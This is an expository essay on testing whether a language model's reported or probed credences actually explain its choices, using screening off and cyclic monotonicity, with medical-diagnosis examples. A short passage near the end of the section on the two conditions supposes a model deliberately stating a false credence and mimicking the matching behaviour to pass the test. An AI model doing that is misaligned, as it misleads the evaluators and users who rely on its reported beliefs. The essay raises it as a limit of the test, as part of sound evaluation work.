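# Testing whether a model's reported or probed credences account for its decisions

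## What the test asks

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from text to predict the next word. People now consult such models on decisions under uncertainty, in medicine and other fields. A user can ask a model how probable something is, such as a patient having heart disease, and also what to do about it. The two answers may not have the same basis. A model might answer "40 per cent" because cautious medical writing tends to contain figures like that, and then choose a treatment on quite different grounds.

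In the conditional-independence test, an experimenter gathers cases for which the model gave the same probability and checks whether its choices among those cases still carry information about the truth. If they do, the model acted on something not reflected in that probability. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed the test for language models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* and ran it on medical diagnosis.

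One of their tasks, on structural heart disease, illustrates the terms. The *world state*, θ, is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The experimenter knows θ but does not give it to the model. The model receives the *evidence*, x, a short prose description of the patient: male, between 50 and 69, in hospital, with a prolonged QRS duration (a sign on the electrocardiogram that the signal to contract is spreading slowly through the heart). From this the model gives a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that the patient has the disease. In a fresh conversation, with the same evidence but without its earlier answer, it chooses an action, A, from an *action menu*: diagnose the disease, diagnose its absence, or defer.

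A *stated credence*, p, is one that the model expresses in words or numbers. Researchers can also train a separate small classifier, called a probe, to compute a *probed credence* from the network's activations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead infer a *latent belief*, z, from a model's answers to many different prompts about the same case, on the view that any single answer is a noisy measure of the belief. The test has the same form if a probed credence or a latent belief replaces p.

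### Screening off

Suppose a model states a credence of 0.4 that each of 1,000 patients is ill, and 400 of them are. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the model can only treat a patient or leave them untreated. Here are two ways it might behave.

| | Ill and treated | Healthy and treated | Ill and untreated | Healthy and untreated | Illness among treated | Illness among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
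| Treats half of each group | 200 | 300 | 200 | 300 | 40% | 40% |
| Treats more of the ill | 280 | 180 | 120 | 420 | 61% | 22% |

In the upper row, once we know that the credence was 0.4, learning that the model treated a patient tells us nothing more about his health. In the lower row, learning that the model treated him raises the probability that he is ill from 40% to 61%, and learning that it didn't lowers the probability to 22%. The model's choices in the lower row are therefore correlated with patients' health, even though its stated credence is the same for all 1,000 patients.

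The model cannot see θ, so it must have used the evidence to do this. Perhaps 460 of the patients had some telling sign on the electrocardiogram, 280 of those 460 were ill, and the model treated exactly the patients with the sign. Its 0.4 would then be a fair average over two groups that it distinguished when deciding whom to treat. An agent whose credence really was 0.4 for every patient would have had no such grounds for treating them differently. Yamin and colleagues write that an agent that acts as this model did must "know more than they say".

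Formally, the action and the world state are *conditionally independent* given the credence when, at every value of p and for every action a on the menu,

Pr(A = a | p, θ = 1) = Pr(A = a | p, θ = 0).

The lower row breaks this equation at a credence of 0.4, because the model treats 70% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. When the equation holds, the credence *screens off* the action from the world state. Any association between the action and the world state that remains after conditioning on the credence is *residual dependence*.

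The test has to compare patients with the same credence, because a model that acts sensibly on its credences will show an association between treatment and illness when patients with different credences are pooled. Suppose the upper row is joined by another 1,000 patients with a stated credence of 0.8, of whom 800 are ill, and the model treats 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy. Across all 2,000 patients, 66% of the treated and 47% of the untreated are ill, but within each credence level the difference is zero. Only an association within a credence level would count against the claim that the credence accounts for the model's decisions.

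Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because tossing a coin for each patient would also produce the upper row. So would a model that tossed a coin and then stated a random credence, a case that Yamin and colleagues raise. They therefore separately require that choices shift systematically as the credence changes.

The term "screening off" comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose posthumous 1956 book *The Direction of Time* tried to analyse causation through probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates it with a barometer. A falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Once someone knows that the pressure has dropped, the barometer doesn't help them predict the storm any better, so the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. Reichenbach also used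 the idea to define when one event lies causally *between* two others, which is closer to the role a credence should play. Illness produces the signs in the evidence, the evidence shapes the credence, and the credence guides the choice.

### Calibration and coherence

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* that most work on uncertainty in language models has studied calibration in isolation from the decisions it supports. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the propositions to which it gives a probability of 80% are true, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated model can still fail the test. In both rows of the table, the model's reported probability is 0.4 and 40% of the patients are ill, so its calibration at that level is perfect, but it fails the test in the lower row.

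A badly calibrated model can also pass the test. Suppose the model states 0.9 for the same 1,000 patients, of whom 400 are ill, and treats half of the ill and half of the healthy. It passes, although only 40% of the patients are ill. More generally, distorting the stated credences does not change the result as long as different credences stay different. A model that always states the square of the credence it acts on will turn 0.4 into 0.16 and 0.8 into 0.64, but the same patients stay grouped together, so the comparison within groups does not change. A pass is therefore not a reason to take the stated number at face value.

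Recalibration does not fix a failure on this test. It replaces each stated probability with a more accurate one, so two patients who had the same probability before will still share one afterwards, even if the model made different decisions about them. Yamin and colleagues tried recalibrating with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing map from stated probabilities to observed frequencies, and the residual dependence remained.

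Even in principle, calibration might not show how confident a model is, because the model could achieve it by imitating the way a well-calibrated person talks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use this possibility to distinguish getting calibrated probabilities out of a model from measuring the model's confidence, two engineering aims that are easy to confuse. Calibrated probabilities may be all anyone needs for a weather forecast, but they are not enough to explain why the model chose as it did.

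Coherence is a separate property, which requires credences to obey the axioms of probability. For example, the credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that, for a single case, assigns a probability of 0.7 to the evidence supporting a claim and 0.6 to the evidence not supporting it. Such failures are common. Across 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, the sum of the probabilities stated by the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B differed from 1 by an average of 0.122. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, the average difference was 0.064.

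Incoherence of this kind need not produce residual dependence. If a model gives 0.7 to "ill" and 0.6 to "not ill" but only its credence in "ill" affects the choice, that credence still screens off the action. Conversely, the failing model in the table may be coherent, giving 0.4 to "ill" and 0.6 to "healthy" every time. Yamin and colleagues measured both properties in the same models. Their coherence check compared a model's probability of disease with a weighted average of the probabilities it gave after learning a further fact about the patient. The weights were the probabilities the model gave to each version of that fact. Models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do well on the coherence check.

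The test also does not measure how good the decisions are. Suppose the penalty is 100 for treating a healthy patient and 1,000 for missing an ill one. Treating then has the lower expected penalty whenever the credence that the patient is ill exceeds 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 0.09. A model that waits until 0.5 will leave many ill patients untreated, but its credence can still screen off the world state from its decisions, because the fault lies in how it weighs the consequences. The experimenter can therefore run the test without knowing what the model is trying to achieve.

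### Three claims of increasing strength

"The model acts on its credence" can mean at least three things.

1. The credence screens off the world state. Among cases with equal p, the action is independent of θ.
2. The credence screens off the evidence. Among cases with equal p, the action is independent of everything in x.
3. The credence mediates the choice. The evidence affects the action only by changing the credence.

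If the credence screens off the evidence, it also screens off the world state, because the model has access to θ only through x. The converse is false. Suppose that half of the 1,000 patients are described in metric units and half in imperial units, that each half contains 200 ill patients, and that the model treats everyone in the metric half and no one in the other. Then 40% of both the treated and the untreated patients are ill, so the credence screens off the world state even though the model based every decision on the units and none on the credence.

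An experimenter might still prefer the weaker claim. A model's choices can depend on wording and layout in ways irrelevant to health, and the test doesn't measure this. It detects information about the illness that affected the choice but wasn't reflected in the credence, which is the omission that matters most to a doctor reading the report. Checking for dependence on one yes-or-no fact is also far easier than checking for dependence on everything a page of prose might contain. However, a model can pass even if much of its behaviour has nothing to do with belief.

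*Mediation* is a causal claim, so no pattern of association is enough to establish it. In Reichenbach's example, if a barometer is perfectly accurate, days with the same reading have the same pressure. The reading therefore screens off the pressure from the storm, yet moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm. A stated credence may be like the needle. In Yamin and colleagues' design it almost certainly is, because the model states its credence in one conversation and chooses in another, so the written number never reaches the choice. If anything mediates, it is a state inside the network that produces both answers. To test for that, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the choice changes with it. If mediation holds, it implies screening off, provided that no hidden factor affects both the credence and the choice.

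### Use as a mark of belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for judging whether something inside a model counts as a belief. It should be accurate where the model could be expected to know the truth, coherent, and uniform across subjects. The fourth criterion is *use*, which requires the model to draw on the representation, in the way that suits a belief, when it works out what to say. They include it because both everyday psychology and decision theory treat beliefs as states that guide action, which is also the reason to expect a credence to affect decisions. For example, a person who believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. If a supposed belief never affected someone's actions in this way, observers would have little reason to think he held it.

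Something can carry information without using it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) observe that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, though nobody thinks the snow knows anything about it. Similarly, a probe may let a researcher read a diagnosis from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information.

Yamin and colleagues present their work as a way to apply the use criterion, but it fits the criterion only partly. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model and would rather find a representation inside the model and alter it, whereas the conditional-independence test requires only the model's outputs. How much this matters depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street distinguish mentalists, who think credences are real states that help cause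 behaviour, from behaviourists, who think they are a formal device for summarising an agent's choices. A behaviourist can treat the fit between credences and choices as most of what there is to establish. For a mentalist, screening off is evidence that credences help cause the choices, but other causal arrangements can also produce it.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, distinguish belief from acceptance to show why a credence's use in decisions is not enough to establish belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a doctor may treat an infection as bacterial and start antibiotics while thinking the odds are even. Acceptance guides action as belief does, but it changes with the practical stakes, while belief should depend only on the evidence. A test with a single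 menu of options and a single set of stakes cannot reveal this difference.

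## Why a belief that guides choice must screen off the state

In expected utility theory, a rational agent has a credence about the state of the world, assigns a utility to each combination of action and state, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The evidence affects the choice only through the credence, so if the agent has the same credence for two patients, it should choose the same action for both, however else they differ. But a language model generates its answers partly at random, so it may treat a patient the first time it is asked and defer the second. The theory behind the test has to allow for this randomness.

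### Choosing with some randomness

*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, an early version of Yamin, Tang and colleagues' (2026) paper on the test, uses the random utility model, which economists have applied to human choices since the 1970s. In this model, the agent adds a random amount to the expected utility of each action before comparing the actions, and these amounts are unrelated to the evidence and the world state. The later version uses a broader class of agents, *perturbed utility maximisers*.

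A perturbed utility maximiser chooses how likely it is to take each action. If its credence that a patient is ill is p, then the expected utility of action a is

vₐ(p) = p · u(a, 1) + (1 − p) · u(a, 0),

where u(a, 1) is the utility of the action if the patient is ill and u(a, 0) its utility if he is healthy. The agent picks the list of probabilities λ, one for each action on the menu, that maximises

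Σₐ λₐ vₐ(p) − C(λ).

The winning list is denoted q(p). The penalty, C, is strictly convex, so a blend of two different lists always has a lower penalty than the average of their penalties. Without the penalty, the agent would always take the best action, but the penalty can make it worthwhile to spread the probability over several actions.

One common choice of penalty is C(λ) = η Σₐ λₐ ln λₐ, which is lowest when all actions are equally likely. The agent then follows the softmax rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(vₐ(p)/η). With the earlier penalties of 100 for treating a healthy patient and 1,000 for missing an ill one, a credence of 0.4 that the patient is ill gives an expected loss of 60 for treating and 400 for not treating. If η is 200, the odds of treating are exp(340/200) to 1, or about 5.5 to 1, so the agent treats about 85% of such patients. That share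 approaches 100% as η approaches zero and 50% as η grows.

Another penalty discourages the agent from leaving a default policy π, which gives the probability of each action if nothing were at stake. The penalty is η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ λₐ ln(λₐ/πₐ), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The probability of each action is then proportional to πₐ exp(vₐ(p)/η). If the default is to treat 20% of patients, the odds of treating in the example fall to about 1.4 to 1, and the agent treats 58%. Developers often use this kind of penalty when training a language model on human feedback, to keep it close to the model they started from.

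The idea of replacing random utilities with a penalty comes from game theory. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that for any distribution of the random amounts that meets some smoothness conditions, some penalty produces exactly the same choice probabilities. The converse is false, because with four or more actions the penalty −Σₐ ln λₐ produces choice probabilities that no random utility model can reproduce. A result about perturbed utility maximisers therefore covers the random utility agents of the earlier version as well as others.

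### The proof

Yamin and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that if an agent of this kind acts on its credence p and reports p truthfully, then p screens off the action from the world state. The argument has four steps.

1. The expected utilities vₐ(p) depend on the evidence only through p.
2. Because the penalty is strictly convex, exactly one list of probabilities is best for given expected utilities. Any two patients with the same p therefore have the same chance of each action, however different their descriptions are.
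3. The agent cannot see θ, so learning θ does not change these chances: Pr(A = a | x, θ) = qₐ(p).
4. Now collect all the ill patients with credence p. Each has probability qₐ(p) of receiving action a, so the average over them is qₐ(p). The same is true of the healthy patients with credence p. Hence Pr(A = a | p, θ = 1) = qₐ(p) = Pr(A = a | p, θ = 0).

The proof does not depend on the values of the utilities. It holds for an agent that strongly wants to avoid missing an illness, for one that barely cares, and even for one that wants to treat only healthy people. So if the equation does not hold for a model's stated credences, no utility function or penalty could make them the credences that such an agent acts on.

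Strict convexity matters in step 2 because it rules out ties. In the example above, an agent with no penalty and a credence of exactly 1/11 would be indifferent between treating and not treating. If it broke the tie by looking at the electrocardiogram, its choices would carry information about the illness even though it was maximising expected utility.

Steps 1 to 3 imply the stronger claim distinguished earlier, that the credence screens off all of the evidence. This is more than the conclusion needs.

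People often depart from expected utility in how they handle risk, and language models may do so too. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, describes the main patterns in people: they judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and distort probabilities. A model of this type might treat a 5% chance of illness as if it were 15% and count every loss double. Yamin and colleagues show that the result survives. They replace the expected utility of each action with

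Vₐ(p) = Σ_θ ω_θ(p) · φ(u(a, θ) − rₐ),

where ω distorts the probabilities, φ gives losses their extra weight, and rₐ is the reference point. However peculiar these functions are, Vₐ still depends on the evidence only through p, so steps 2 to 4 go through as before. Aversion to risk or loss is therefore no excuse for failing the test. The reference point must not vary with the evidence in some other way, though. The result would not cover a model that judged each treatment against the patient's present state of health as described in x.

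### When evidence affects what the agent wants

The utility function u(a, θ) does not depend on the evidence x. An agent may care about what it does and whether the patient is ill, but not about who the patient is. If utility could depend on x without restriction, no choice could fail the test, because we could explain any choice by supposing that the agent valued that action for that patient.

Economists face the same difficulty when they study people. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) analyses how New York City judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Judges are supposed to consider the risk that the defendant will not return to court. But if every recorded characteristic of the defendant may directly affect the judge's utility, then any pattern of release rates is consistent with a judge who has accurate beliefs and maximises expected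 utility. To make the theory testable, a researcher has to assume that some characteristics matter only as evidence of risk. For example, the defendant's race might directly affect the judge's utility, while a history of missed court dates affects only the judge's prediction. Using such assumptions and bounds on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes.

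The test for language models makes the strongest possible assumption of this type, that utility does not depend on any of the evidence. This is reasonable if the task is to name a diagnosis and a correct diagnosis is worth the same for every patient, but much less reasonable for treatment. A doctor may properly hesitate to operate on a frail man of 85, even if he is no more likely to be ill than a man of 40, because the operation is more dangerous for the older man.

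Suppose a model believes, and states, that each of 1,000 patients has a 0.4 chance of being ill. Half of the patients are over 75. The treatment is hard on older people, so the model treats 30% of the over-75s and 70% of the others. The model has no other information about who is ill, and within each age group its choices are unrelated to illness. However, illness is in fact more common in the older group.

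| | Patients | Ill | Treated | Ill and treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 500 | 250 | 150 | 75 |
| 75 or under | 500 | 150 | 350 | 105 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 180 |

Only 36% of the treated patients are ill, compared with 44% of the untreated, so the model fails the test. The model believes that the risk is the same at all ages, and it acts on a legitimate concern about side effects. An experimenter might wrongly conclude from the failure that it knew something about who was ill and concealed it.

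The false alarm occurs because the model's decisions depend on age itself, and its credences don't reflect that age predicts illness among these patients. If the credences accounted for age properly, older and younger patients with a credence of 0.4 would be equally likely to be ill, and treating fewer of the older ones would produce no association between treatment and illness among them.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by comparing patients of the same age. In the table, 50% of the over-75s and 30% of the younger patients are ill whether treated or not, so the association disappears within each age group. But if the experimenter compared only patients with identical descriptions, every model would pass, because a model that sees only the description x cannot respond to differences between patients who share it. Rambachan found the same problem when every characteristic could affect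 utility. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which features of the case may affect the model's utility directly, and how convincing a failure is depends on how well that decision is justified.

The penalty C must also be the same for every case. A model might have learned to defer whenever a description mentions a child, whatever its credence. Its default policy would then vary with the evidence, which could produce residual dependence in the same way.

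### Passing without acting on the credence

Screening off is necessary but not sufficient for a credence to guide choice in this way, since random actions with random credences will also pass the test.

A more troublesome case is a model whose stated credences are accurate, in the sense that p equals the true probability of illness given x. Any action based on x alone will then pass the test, even if the model ignored its credence when choosing. The derivation takes three lines:

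Pr(θ = 1 | p, A = a) = E[Pr(θ = 1 | x, A = a) | p, A = a]

= E[Pr(θ = 1 | x) | p, A = a]

= E[p | p, A = a] = p.

The first line averages over the descriptions of all patients with credence p who received action a. The second holds because the model's action depends only on x and chance, so the action gives no information about the illness beyond what x already gives. The third substitutes the accurate credence. The result does not depend on a, so among these patients the proportion who are ill is p whether or not they were treated.

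A model could state accurate credences but decide by a rule of thumb, treating only patients with a prolonged QRS duration. Among 1,000 patients whose true risk is 40%, 600 might have a prolonged QRS, while the other 400 have the same risk based on other signs, such as their age and a thickened heart muscle. Then 240 of the 600 treated patients and 160 of the 400 untreated patients would be ill. Both proportions are 40%, so the model passes the test even though its credence played no part in the choice.

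Accuracy in this sense requires a credence to be right for every description, while calibration only requires it to be right on average over all the patients who receive it. The failing model described earlier was calibrated at 0.4, but that figure was wrong both for patients with the telling sign and for those without it, so the model's choices could still provide information about the state beyond what the credence provided.

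The derivation parallels a well-known result in statistics. In *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) considered how to compare treated and untreated people when nobody assigned the treatment at random. They defined the *propensity score* as the probability that a person receives the treatment, given all of their recorded characteristics. Suppose that, among people with identical recorded characteristics, receiving the treatment is unrelated to how they would respond with or without it. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that the same is then true among people with the same propensity score. Researchers can therefore match people on one number instead of dozens of characteristics.

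The test's blind spot follows from this theorem when "receives the treatment" is replaced with "is ill", the propensity score with the accurate credence, and the response with the model's action. The model sees only a patient's description, so among patients with identical descriptions, its action is unrelated to illness. By the same proof as before, its action is also unrelated to illness among patients with the same accurate credence, even if their descriptions differ. The test is therefore guaranteed to pass models that the experimenter would like to catch.

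Rosenbaum and Rubin also proved that researchers can match on any score that gives different values to people with different propensity scores. The test therefore cannot detect wrong credences if patients with the same stated credence always have the same true risk. For example, a model that states the square of the true probability will pass however it acts. But if a model gives the same credence to two descriptions with different true risks, it will fail under some ways of acting, such as treating everyone who fits one description and nobody who fits the other.

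A pass therefore means more when the credences are inaccurate, because the model could then have failed. Experimenters can often check how accurate the credences are. Yamin and colleagues, for example, estimated the true risks in their heart disease task from hospital records, leaving out combinations of characteristics shared by fewer than 100 patients. Experimenters can use such estimates to calculate how much residual dependence a model could have shown at each credence. As models get better at prediction, that amount shrinks, and the test becomes easier to pass regardless of how they decide. The test also becomes easier to pass when the credences come from a probe trained to predict the illness.

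### Choices must move with the credence

Smolin and Wilder also point out that a single real number can encode arbitrary behaviour unless something restricts how the number relates to the actions. A model could report 0.401 for the patients it is going to treat and 0.402 for the ones it isn't. Its credence would then completely determine its action, so among patients with the same credence, the action could not vary with illness. But nobody would say that the model treats the first group because it thinks they are 0.1 percentage points less likely to be ill.

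An agent that uses its credence as a credence should change its choices in an orderly way as the number rises. The general form of this requirement is *cyclic monotonicity*. Take any set of credences p₁, …, p_M, and arrange them in a circle so that p₁ follows p_M. At each credence the agent has its own list of choice probabilities. Now make it use, at each credence, the list that belongs to the previous one. If the agent is a perturbed utility maximiser, this swap cannot raise its total expected utility:

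Σₘ q(pₘ) · v(pₘ) ≥ Σₘ q(pₘ) · v(pₘ₊₁).

Here q · v is the expected utility of a list: each action's probability multiplied by its expected utility, summed over actions. Yamin and colleagues prove the inequality above in their Proposition 2. At each credence, the agent could have used the list from the neighbouring credence but did not, so the list it used must be at least as good after subtracting each list's penalty. Summing these comparisons around the circle gives the inequality, because each list's penalty appears once on each side and cancels.

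Economists had used the same condition to test the hypothesis that people make mistakes but choose an action more often when its expected payoff rises. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, applied it to laboratory games of matching pennies with varying payoffs. When they pooled all the players, the data clearly violated the condition, but for more than half of the players tested individually, they could not reject it. Because they had set the payoffs, they could compute expected utilities by assuming that players were risk-neutral. An experimenter working with a language model does not know its utilities and has to ask whether any utilities would fit.

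This becomes manageable when the world has only two states. For each action, let dₐ = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), the amount by which the action is better if the patient is ill than if he is healthy. In the example with two penalties, d is 100 for treating and −1,000 for not treating. Proposition 3 of Yamin and colleagues states that cyclic monotonicity then amounts to the requirement that

m(p) = Σₐ qₐ(p) · dₐ

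never falls as p rises. For a perturbed utility maximiser, m must also rise strictly wherever the choice probabilities change. In other words, as illness becomes more likely, the agent's choices must shift on balance towards actions that are better for the ill.

For two credences, p and a higher one, p′, the inequality reduces to (p′ − p)(m(p′) − m(p)) ≥ 0, because expected utility is linear in p with slope dₐ. Since p′ is greater than p, m(p′) must be at least m(p). Yamin and colleagues show that if m never decreases as credence rises, longer circles add no further restriction.

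With only two actions, the condition is that the share of patients treated moves in one direction as the credence rises. This condition, like the version with more actions, still holds under the distortions of prospect theory as long as the weights on the two states add up to 1. The weight on illness is then an increasing function of p, so replacing p with that weight leaves the order of the cases unchanged.

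With three or more actions, checking them two at a time requires an extra assumption, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which the relative popularity of two options does not depend on which other options are available. The early version of the paper used such a check, testing for each pair of actions whether one action's share of the pair's combined choices rose or fell steadily with the credence. Without the assumption, a perturbed utility maximiser can fail this check. Suppose the shares of no, defer and yes are (0.8, 0.2, 0) at low credences, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) at middling ones and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) at high ones. Deferral's share of the "no" and "defer" answers falls from 20% to 14% and then rises to 50%, which breaks the pairwise rule. Yet if d is 0 for no, 0.5 for defer and 1 for yes, m rises from 0.1 to 0.35 to 0.7, as the theory requires.

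### The signed margin

Since the values of d are unknown, Yamin and colleagues search for those that fit best. They sort the cases by credence into bins (five in their experiments) and record the share of each action in each bin. They then find the values of d that maximise the smallest increase in m from one bin to the next. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and exactly.

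Multiplying all the d's by ten would multiply every increase by ten, and setting them all equal would make every increase zero. The program therefore fixes the scale by keeping each d between 0 and 1, with one action at exactly 0 and another at exactly 1. It tries every choice of these two actions and keeps the best result, the signed margin γ̂, which lies between −1 and 1. It skips pairs of neighbouring bins with identical shares, since m cannot change between them. By Proposition 4, γ̂ is positive exactly when some set of utilities makes m rise between every two neighbouring bins whose shares differ. If γ̂ is zero, some utilities keep m from falling, but none make it rise between every such pair. If γ̂ is negative, m falls somewhere whatever the utilities are.

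Here is an example with three bins.

| Credence | No | Defer | Yes | m, with d = (0, 0.75, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

If d is 0 for no, 1 for yes and δ for defer, then m rises by 0.2 + 0.2δ from the low to the middle bin and by 0.5 − 0.2δ from the middle to the high bin. These increases are equal at δ = 0.75, where both are 0.35. For any choice of d, the two increases sum to 0.7 times the difference between d for yes and d for no. That difference is at most 1, so the smaller increase cannot exceed 0.35, and the margin is therefore 0.35.

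Any δ from 0 to 1 would have given a positive margin. The program reports only 0.75 because it gives the largest margin, so 0.75 is not an estimate of how much this model values deferring.

The condition is also lenient, because the utilities are so free. If the middle and high rows of the table are swapped, the model says yes to 70% of patients at middling credences and to only 20% at high ones. The program still finds a positive margin of about 0.12, although this behaviour looks muddled. It sets d to 0 for no, 1 for defer and 1/6 for yes, as if deferring were the action that most benefited an ill patient. An experimenter who finds this absurd can require that yes has the highest d and no the lowest. The best margin is then −0.3, a clear violation. Two actions leave much less room for such reinterpretation. A model that treats 20%, then 70%, then 40% of patients as its credence rises has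 a margin of −0.3 under any utilities.

### What the two conditions establish together

Proposition 5 of Yamin and colleagues brings screening off and cyclic monotonicity together. Record, for many cases, the stated credence, the true state and the action. Suppose that the credence screens off the action from the state, and that the choice shares are cyclically monotone for some utilities that are not trivial. Then there is a perturbed utility maximiser that truly holds the stated credences and would produce exactly the same data. If either condition fails, there is no such agent. (The proposition allows the penalty to be merely convex, so ties are possible, but the agent's choice probabilities still depend only on its credence.)

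The earlier propositions show that both conditions are necessary. The proof shows that they are also sufficient by constructing the agent. A theorem by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar guarantees that cyclically monotone choice probabilities are the slopes of some convex function of the expected utilities. That function can be used to compute a penalty for which those probabilities are optimal. In each case, the agent holds the stated credence and draws its action with the probabilities observed for that credence. Because the model's actions carried no information about the state beyond the credence, the agent takes each action as often as the model does, for both ill and healthy patients.

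If a model meets both conditions, these three variables therefore provide no evidence against the claim that it acts on its stated credences. Yamin and colleagues describe this result as closer to failing to falsify the report than to proving that the model holds the belief.

A model that tosses a coin for every patient meets both of the proposition's conditions. Its choice shares never change, so m never falls, and a large enough penalty for departing from even odds would make this behaviour optimal. Only the separate requirement that choices shift with the credence excludes it.

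The two conditions also depend only on how the credences group and order the cases, so squaring every credence still doesn't change the result. A model that passes would still pass if it misread the question and always gave the probability that the patient was healthy, because the program could account for its choices by assigning it a preference for treating healthy people. The conditions can therefore support the claim that the stated credence contains the information the model acts on, but not that the model acts on that number itself.

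This looseness comes from assuming nothing about what the model wants. Suppose one doctor thinks the odds of illness are 2 to 3 and regards missing an illness as ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Another thinks the odds are 1 to 3 and regards missing an illness as twenty times as bad. They will make the same decision, and if their odds differ by this factor of two for every patient, they will always agree. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains that identifying beliefs from choices requires either assuming that utilities do not depend on the state or going well beyond ordinary data on choices. Traditional methods of eliciting beliefs from people pay them for accuracy and assume that they want more money, which lets the methods arrive at a particular number. An experimenter can ask a language model for its credence directly and repeat the decision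 in fresh conversations, but cannot be sure that any reward matters to the model.

The conditions also do not exclude the rule of thumb described above. Suppose a model has accurate credences and treats exactly the patients with a prolonged QRS, who make up 20% of patients at a credence of 0.2, 60% at 0.4 and 90% at 0.8. It passes the screening-off test because its credences are accurate, and it satisfies cyclic monotonicity because a prolonged QRS is more common among patients at higher risk. Data on credences, states and actions cannot distinguish this model from an agent that weighs its credence and chooses with some randomness.

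The experimenter can also ask the model about the same patient repeatedly, however. At a credence of 0.4, a perturbed utility maximiser that treats 60% of patients would treat any one of them about 60% of the time, whereas the rule-of-thumb model would treat some of them every time and the rest never. Yamin and colleagues call their two conditions the full testable implications of holding a belief, given only the model's outputs and no assumptions about its utilities. This claim is right for the joint distribution of credence, state and action. Data on how the model responds to particular descriptions would allow a stricter test, but a model could also fail that test because of harmless sensitivity to wording.

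Deliberate deception is harder to exclude. A model that thought a patient very likely to be ill could state a credence of 0.4, work out what an agent with that credence would do, and do it. If it kept this up for every case in the experiment, its answers would satisfy both conditions. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass this way, because the conditions apply only to the cases the experimenter has tested.

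## Designing decision tasks with a finite action menu

Yamin and colleagues collected credences, actions and true world states for four conditions: structural heart disease, diabetes, colic in crying infants and fever in children.

1. Sample cases with known outcomes. For heart disease, they used records of more than 100,000 hospital visits with both an electrocardiogram and an ultrasound scan of the heart. They chose 200 cases, spread roughly evenly over the whole range of true risk.
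2. Elicit the credence. They described the patient and asked for the probabilities of "No" and "Yes", one per line, with no other text.
3. Elicit the action. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same description and asked for a decision.
4. Repeat. They put each case through the procedure five times, because a model's answers vary from one conversation to the next.

This gives 1,000 rows for each model and condition. But the five rows about one patient share a single true state, so the analysis has to keep them together.

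For the colic and fever tasks, a paediatrics expert had specified how symptoms and conditions depend on one another, and the cases came from that specification. The world state in these tasks is therefore an outcome under the expert's model, not a real child's diagnosis.

### Separate conversations

If a model has already written "0.4" in a conversation, it can refer to that number when it chooses and make its choice consistent with it. It might then pass the test even if it would have decided on other grounds without being asked for a probability.

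Researchers who study human decisions have long worried that asking people to state their beliefs changes what they then do. Rachel Croson reported in 2000 that people paid less into a shared fund when they had to state their beliefs about what others would pay than when they were not asked. Wilcox and Feltovich, in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, ran a similar experiment, did not see the effect, and could not fully explain the difference. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, reviewed the wider evidence and found it mixed.

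Paying participants for both their decisions and their predictions can also distort the beliefs they report. Someone who takes a risk on a partner's cooperation can hedge by stating a pessimistic belief, which earns her something if the partner lets her down. Blanco and colleagues compared participants who could hedge in this way with others who were paid for either the decision or the prediction, chosen at random, and found no sign of hedging. In the published version of 2010, however, they report that many people do hedge when the opportunity is obvious and the incentive is strong.

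A language model in a fresh conversation has no memory of the other question, so neither problem arises. But a model that reasons at length before answering may reach different conclusions about the patient when it states its credence and when it chooses an action. In one of their experiments, Smolin and Wilder had the model reason about a case once and then asked each question in a separate continuation of that reasoning. The credence and the action were then based on the same reasoning, but neither answer was in the model's context when it gave the other.

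### State-dependent choice data

Economists collect data of nearly the same form. Someone who takes an orange when an apple was also on offer may prefer oranges, or may not have noticed the apple. Caplin (2016) argues in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that we cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right, a problem Block and Marschak raised in 1960. He recommends collecting *state-dependent stochastic choice data*, which record how often people take each action in each state of the world.

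In the opening example, the model that treated more of the ill gave treatment to 70% of the ill and 30% of the healthy at a credence of 0.4. These two rates are the model's data at that credence.

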